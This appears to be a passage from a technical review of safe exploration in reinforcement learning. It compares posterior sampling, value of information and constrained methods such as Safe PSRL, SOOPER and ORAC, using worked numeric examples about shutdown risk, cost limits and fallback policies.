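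Zhang also states a theorem that CDPO's expected regret is at most three times any bound that holds for posterior sampling. The earlier example, with a standard action worth 1 and a new one with a 10 per cent chance of being worth 2, appears to contradict it. If CDPO starts from the pessimistic model, which the theorem allows, both of its steps always choose the standard action, so its expected regret grows without limit while posterior sampling's does not. The proof relies on the model becoming accurate along the path of a sampled policy, but CDPO follows a different policy and may never collect data there.

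### Value of information for robots

None of these five studies tests VPI or the knowledge gradient. H-UCRL and HOT-GP build optimism into their predictions, while SOMBRL and COMBRL use an uncertainty bonus.

In principle, VPI could help when actions carry a penalty. In the pendulum example with a penalty of 0.2, greedy planning attempts the swing-up only if its probability of success is above 6.7 per cent. Adding the VPI of the swing-up policy lowers this threshold to 3.4 per cent. If the learner also counts the benefit in 49 later episodes, the threshold falls to 0.14 per cent. The calculation has to treat the swing-up as a single choice, because one push gives almost no information about whether the pendulum can reach the top.

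That probability is hard to estimate. After the first episode of Curi and colleagues' test, none of the five networks gave a policy that could swing the pendulum up. VPI calculated from those networks would have been zero, however many episodes remained. VPI may therefore fail for the same reason as sampling, since both need at least one complete model in which the manoeuvre works. The bonus only needs the models to disagree about the next state, which can happen even in a small ensemble.

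It is therefore unknown whether VPI's focus on useful information would make up for its need for a better posterior. A test could compare greedy planning, sampling, VPI and an uncertainty bonus on the pendulum with the same model, planner and penalties. Adding a second moving part that is hard to learn but doesn't affect the reward would show how much time the bonus wastes on irrelevant uncertainty, and whether VPI avoids this.

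## Learning under hard safety limits

Systems such as power grids and heavy machines need a hard safety limit that holds during learning as well as afterwards, because a blackout or a wrecked machine may rule out another attempt. A failed pendulum swing-up, by contrast, loses only an episode. Greedy selection, posterior sampling and VPI do not include a hard safety limit.

### An action that may shut the system down

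Suppose action 1 is either worth 20, with probability 0.9, or shuts the system down permanently, which is worth −100. Its mean value is 8, and a single trial would show which case holds. Action 2 cannot cause a shutdown, and its value has a normal posterior with mean 7.9 and standard deviation 1.38.

Greedy selection takes action 1 because 8 is more than 7.9. Sampling draws a value of 20 for action 1 nine times in ten, and a draw for action 2 practically never reaches 20, so sampling takes action 1 on 90 per cent of visits. The VPI of action 1 is 0.1 × (7.9 + 100) = 10.8, which is the expected gain from learning whether action 1 would cause a shutdown and switching to action 2 if it would. The VPI of action 2 is 0.5. Adding these to 8 and 7.9 gives scores of 18.8 and 8.4, so the VPI rule also takes action 1.

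The credit of 10.8 is a mistake because the learner can discover the shutdown only by causing it, and then it has no decisions left to improve. Without the credit, action 1 would score 8.0, which is lower than action 2's score. The credit would be correct if the information came from another source, such as a test in an accurate simulator, because the learner could still choose action 2 after seeing the result.

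A designer might try to prevent the shutdown by giving it a larger penalty.

| Value of a shutdown | Greedy | Sampling | VPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | Action 1 | Action 1 on 90% of visits | Action 1 (18.8 against 8.4) |
| −200 | Action 2 | Action 1 on 90% of visits | Action 1 (8.9 against 7.9) |
| −1,000 | Action 2 | Action 1 on 90% of visits | Action 2 (7.9 against −71.1) |

Greedy selection avoids action 1 once the penalty exceeds 101, and VPI avoids it once the penalty exceeds about 210. No penalty changes the choices made by sampling, which depend only on how likely each action is to be the best. A sampling learner has a 0.99 probability of having tried action 1 by its second visit. The penalty needed to deter greedy selection and VPI also depends on the alternatives. If action 2 were worth −50, a greedy learner would risk the shutdown at any penalty below 680.

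The earlier examples were less extreme. The learner in the trap maze could recover its losses, although a sampled controller gain that destabilises a regulator can do serious damage before the learner corrects it.

### A separate cost with a limit

The usual remedy is to record harm separately from reward. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, each step has a reward $r$ and a cost $c$, and the learner looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

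$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi, f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost when the system follows the dynamics $f$, and $d$ is the limit. If a shutdown has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, action 1 has an expected cost of 0.1 under the posterior, so the limit rules it out however large its reward. Any of the three selection rules can then choose among the actions that remain.

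The learner does not know $f$, so it also has to decide which estimate of the cost to use. An average over the posterior permits an action with a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a shutdown, since 0.005 is below the limit. A pessimistic learner requires the cost to stay within the limit under every model it considers plausible:

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

A learner that overestimates an action's reward can correct the error by trying the action and receiving less than it predicted, but correcting an underestimated cost this way can break the safety limit. Many safe learning methods are therefore optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. They explore promising actions but exclude those that might be too harmful.

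### Posterior sampling with constraints

Posterior sampling extends naturally to constrained problems. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a learner that draws one model per episode and uses linear programming to find the best policy that meets the cost limits under that model. The paper bounds regret for both reward and costs.

A policy that respects the limit in a sampled model may still violate it in the real system. In the shutdown example, nine draws in ten contain no shutdown, so the limit has no effect in them. A sampled model may also have no policy that satisfies the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) therefore assumes that some policy stays below the limit, by a wider margin for its sampling algorithm than for its optimistic one. One of the algorithms in *An Empirical Evaluation of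 Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) samples the transitions but uses average observed costs, so it ignores uncertainty about costs and treats an estimate from two observations like one from two thousand.

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, add pessimism by tightening the cost limit from $d$ to $d - \epsilon_k$ in episode $k$, where the margin $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Their learner, Safe PSRL, samples a model from its posterior and maximises reward minus a weighted cost. The weight starts at zero, rises when the predicted cost exceeds the tightened limit, and falls otherwise. Over $K$ episodes, the errors from using sampled models add up to about $\sqrt{K}$. The margins also add up to about $\sqrt{K}$ and cancel these errors, so the total expected violation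 stays below a constant however long the learner runs.

This guarantee is weaker than it seems because the total counts episodes below the limit as negative, so cautious episodes can offset violations. The constant can also be very large. Kalagarla and colleagues tested a media-streaming device with 11 buffer levels and two connection speeds, and limited it to an average of five uses of the faster connection in ten steps. For this problem, the proof doesn't limit violations in about the first 1.2 million episodes, and the experiment lasted 400,000. The experiment also used only a twentieth of the margin that the theorem requires.

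In the experiment, a few of the first policies broke the limit because the weight on cost had not yet risen far enough. After that, Safe PSRL met the limit in almost every episode and had much lower reward regret than DOPE, an algorithm that starts from a known safe policy. A few early violations hardly matter when they only mean using a fast connection too often, but in the shutdown example the first violation would end the run.

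In *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) count every violation in full, so later caution cannot cancel it. They study problems with a single state and a continuous range of actions, where the reward and the constrained quantities are unknown linear functions of the action. Their learner samples these functions and finds the best action under the sample. Because that action may be unsafe, one version of the algorithm moves it towards an action known to be safe.

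Suppose the known safe action is to do nothing, and the learner proposes an action that would load a power line to an estimated 0.9 of its capacity, with an uncertainty of 0.6. The load could reach 1.5 times capacity, so the learner takes only two-thirds of the proposed action. Once the uncertainty falls to 0.1, the learner can take the whole action. This version has a high probability of never violating a constraint.

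This safety increases regret. The regret bound contains the factor $1 + \Delta/\Gamma$, where $\Delta$ is the reward lost by taking the safe action instead of the best one and $\Gamma$ is the safe action's distance from the limit. If $\Delta$ is 0.5, the factor is 3 with a margin of 0.25 and 11 with a margin of 0.05. A known safe action close to the limit therefore allows little exploration. Without a known safe action, total violations grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Scaling back also requires that half an action has half the effect, which is not true of an on/off action such as shutting the system down.

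### Checking many sampled models

A learner can make sampling more cautious by requiring a policy to respect the limit in many sampled models. In the shutdown example, the chance of missing the danger is 90 per cent with a single draw, 12 per cent with 20 independent draws and 1 per cent with 44. If the danger had a probability of only 1 per cent, it would take 459 draws to reduce the chance of missing it to 1 per cent. Drawing new models for every episode would undo much of this protection. With 20 new draws per episode, there is a more than 90 per cent chance of missing the danger in at least one of 20 episodes.

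In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a learner that draws its models only once, from a Gaussian process prior, and clips them to the range that the data still allow. It then chooses the policy with the highest reward under the average model, among those that meet a slightly tightened cost limit in every sampled model. The policy must also pass through states and actions whose total uncertainty exceeds a threshold, but this requirement has no effect if the greedy policy is already informative enough.

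With high probability, every policy the learner uses meets the true cost limit if at least one sampled model is close to the real system. Drawing such a model can take a very large number of samples. Suppose there are four state variables, the prior norm bound is 2, and a random draw for each variable has a 5 per cent chance of staying within the tolerance of the prior mean. The formula then gives about 1.4 billion models for 95 per cent confidence. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large, but report that far fewer models were enough in practice.

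On simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, over five seeds, the learner stayed within the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked the cost only under the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks. In a test on a real radio-controlled car, the learner used an ensemble of neural networks and started from recorded data. Checking the cost across the whole ensemble kept the car within the limit, while using the average estimate led to higher costs during training. The car experiment had only three seeds, but its result agrees with the simulations and isolates the effect of pessimism about cost.

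### SOOPER: exploration with a fallback policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let a learner explore as long as it can still hand control to a trusted policy. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a *prior policy* trained on recorded data or in a simulator to be safe but not necessarily good. Each episode then works as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action $a$ in state $s$.
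2. It adds the cost so far, $c_{<t}$, to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking $a$ and then following the prior policy.
3. If the total is below the limit $d$, it takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy chooses.
4. After the episode, it updates its model of the system and trains a new exploring policy on simulated experience.

The pessimistic estimate treats uncertainty as an additional cost:

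$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the model's epistemic uncertainty and $\lambda$ is the weight on pessimism. The learner takes the action only if $c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s,a) < d$.

Suppose the limit is 10, the learner has already incurred a cost of 4, and $\gamma^t$ is 0.9. The proposed action has an expected future cost of 4 and an uncertainty penalty of 3. The total is 4 + 0.9 × 7 = 10.3, which is above the limit, so the prior policy takes over. Once more data have reduced the penalty to 1, the total is 8.5 and the learner can try the action.

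The exploring policy trains in the learned model, where breaking the limit does no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the safety check used on the real system would hand control to the prior policy, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid the handover if it can earn more by staying in control. The training reward also includes an uncertainty bonus, which encourages the learner to look for higher rewards and to collect data that make the cost estimates less pessimistic, even where it expects little reward. Without such data, the best policy could stay outside the permitted set indefinitely.

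### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Their proof proceeds step by step, using the fact that before each action the learner has confirmed that it can take that action, follow the prior policy afterwards and still stay within the limit.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The true dynamics must be smooth with known bounds and lie within the model's uncertainty intervals, and the noise must be Gaussian. The prior policy must meet the limit under every initially plausible model and, from any state, incur no more cost than the best constrained policy. For example, a car's prior policy must cope with any position and speed the exploring policy might reach, including some its designers never tried.

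The weight on pessimism in the theorem is also very high. It is about 5,900 with a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, a confidence multiplier of 2, noise of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add 5.9 to the estimated cost of every step, so the prior policy would stay in control most of the time.

Regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ is the most information the data could provide about the dynamics. For the common Gaussian process used in the SOMBRL example, with three state and action variables, the bound on average regret starts to fall only after more than 100 billion episodes.

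### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

In practice, SOOPER uses an ensemble of neural networks, so the safety theorem does not strictly apply. Wendl and colleagues tested it on five simulated control tasks, with five seeds each. They trained the prior policies under altered dynamics, such as a different pole length, then continued learning under the true ones. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each, it matched or beat the final reward of every other method that also stayed within the limit. It also worked on a cart-pole task with camera images instead of measured positions.

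These costs are averages over 128 trajectories, which suits a limit on expected cost but can hide a single bad trajectory.

The hardware test used a radio-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five seeds, online learning roughly doubled the reward while the measured cost stayed within the limit. A second version started from a policy trained on 25,000 recorded transitions, about ten minutes of driving, and also improved without exceeding the limit. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy on impact, so the car could have touched a tyre gently and still stayed within the limit.

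In further tests on the simulated cart-pole, a learner with a higher weight on pessimism met the limit more reliably but earned slightly less reward, because it could try fewer actions. An intermediate exploration bonus worked best. With a smaller bonus, the learner did not expand its set of permitted policies enough, and with a larger one it spent too much time exploring.

The prior policy also speeds up learning. In a navigation task with a small target, Wendl and colleagues compared a policy trained on a larger target with a hand-written braking rule. Braking kept the robot within the limit, but learning was slower. Two learners that started their exploring policies from scratch did not converge within 200 episodes, even though one had the trained policy as its fallback. A fallback that can make progress towards the goal is therefore more useful than one that only stops, provided the learner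 also uses it as a starting point for exploration.

No experiment compared greedy selection, posterior sampling and VPI with the same safety check. SOOPER's check controls only which actions the learner may carry out, so in principle it could be used with any of the three rules.

### Abstaining instead of acting

The simplest fallback is to do nothing, which works for a trading program but not for a car at motorway speed. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a learner that receives an input and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or *commits* to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on familiar inputs, represented by the origin, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs.

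Many bandit algorithms try every action at least once, which can be disastrous here. Suppose the reward for committing is $1 - L\lVert x \rVert$ and the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite. Then an algorithm that always commits on the first step has infinite expected regret.

Abstaining also has limits. Suppose the learner makes 1,000 decisions, every input is at distance 1,000, and $L$ is 1. Committing might earn 1 each time or lose 999 each time. A learner that commits even once loses 999 in the bad case, while one that always abstains forgoes a total of 1,000 in the good case. No algorithm can do well in both cases, because abstaining provides no information. This is a version of the "Heaven or Hell" problem with the added option of refusing to choose.

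Liaw and Plaut's algorithm is pessimistic about unfamiliar inputs and always abstains at distances above about $\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of decisions. Within that radius it is optimistic. It divides the inputs into small cells and commits in each until the data show that committing there is harmful. For a million decisions, the radius is 13.8, so with $L = 1$ the learner may incur a loss of around 13 on a single decision, which is small relative to the length of the task but can still be serious.

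The method's regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, $T$, for any fixed distribution of inputs. The main term grows roughly as $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$ with $n$ input variables. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 10,000 after a million decisions with one variable and about 316,000 with ten, so the method is practical only for problems with few variables.

In medicine, safety often means doing no worse than the standard treatment. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) estimates an upper limit on how well a patient would have done under standard care and compares the new treatment with that limit. The method keeps the rate of violations below a level the user chooses. A level of 1 per cent still permits ten harmful choices among 1,000 patients, so the method is unsuitable where a single failure is unacceptable.

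### Can caution cause lock-in?

A learner that avoids an action because of a pessimistic cost estimate collects no data that could correct the estimate. Greedy lock-in works the same way, except that the learner underestimates a reward instead of overestimating a cost. In the shutdown example, a cautious learner takes action 2 for ever, although action 1 has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and worth 12.1 more.

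*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a small maze with two routes. The short route usually has a low cost, but occasionally a guard appears and the cost is far above the limit. The long route always has the same acceptable cost. A learner that limits only the average cost takes the short route. A *risk-averse* learner instead limits the average cost of the worst outcomes, known as conditional value at risk. The earlier policy, with a cost of 2,000 in one episode out of a hundred, meets an average limit of 25, but its cost averages 400 over the worst 5 per cent of episodes.

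The risk-averse learner should have taken the long route, but when the guard was rare, it sometimes took neither route and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that the learner overestimated the long route's cost and therefore didn't explore it.

Their remedy, ORAC, explores using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and several networks' estimates of a route's worst-case cost average 30, with a standard deviation of 8. ORAC might use 30 − 8 = 22 and explore the route, whereas a pessimistic learner would use 38 and avoid it. In the maze, ORAC found the long route. It also balanced reward and cost better than other risk-averse methods on simulated robots and a building energy task.

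ORAC escapes lock-in by risking violations of the limit while it explores, even though its final policy can be risk-averse. SOOPER is designed to avoid that risk. If the true cost is 38, ORAC discovers this by breaking the limit. That is acceptable in a simulator, or where the limit concerns energy bills, but not where the first violation may do permanent harm.

Defenders of caution can reply that an engineer can correct an overly cautious learner later, with better data or a higher limit, but cannot undo a shutdown. This argument is strong when failure is irreversible, but caution can still reduce reward. In the streaming test, DOPE relied on its safe policy for so long that its reward regret grew almost in proportion to time.

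A second reply is that a cautious learner can still explore. SOOPER gathers data near the limit of what it is allowed to do, and because similar states and actions have similar effects, those data also reduce uncertainty slightly beyond that limit. On two simulated tasks, the learner used the prior policy less often as training went on. That trend alone does not rule out lock-in, since SOOPER's training also rewards avoiding handovers to the prior policy. The higher rewards are better evidence against lock-in, as are the results from one navigation task, where three prior policies with different degrees of caution all led to near-optimal performance.

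Gradual expansion can reach a better policy only if a continuous series of safe policies connects it to the starting one. The optimality theorem of Vignola and colleagues covers only policies that the learner can reach this way. If every route to a better policy passes through unsafe ones, their learner stops at the best policy it can reach safely. Smoothness does not help in the shutdown example either, because action 2 gives no information about action 1.

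Such a learner needs information from outside, such as a simulator test or an expert's advice. VPI can help decide what to test. With action 1 ruled out, an accurate test would raise the expected value of the decision from 7.9 to 18.8, so the test would be worth up to 10.9.
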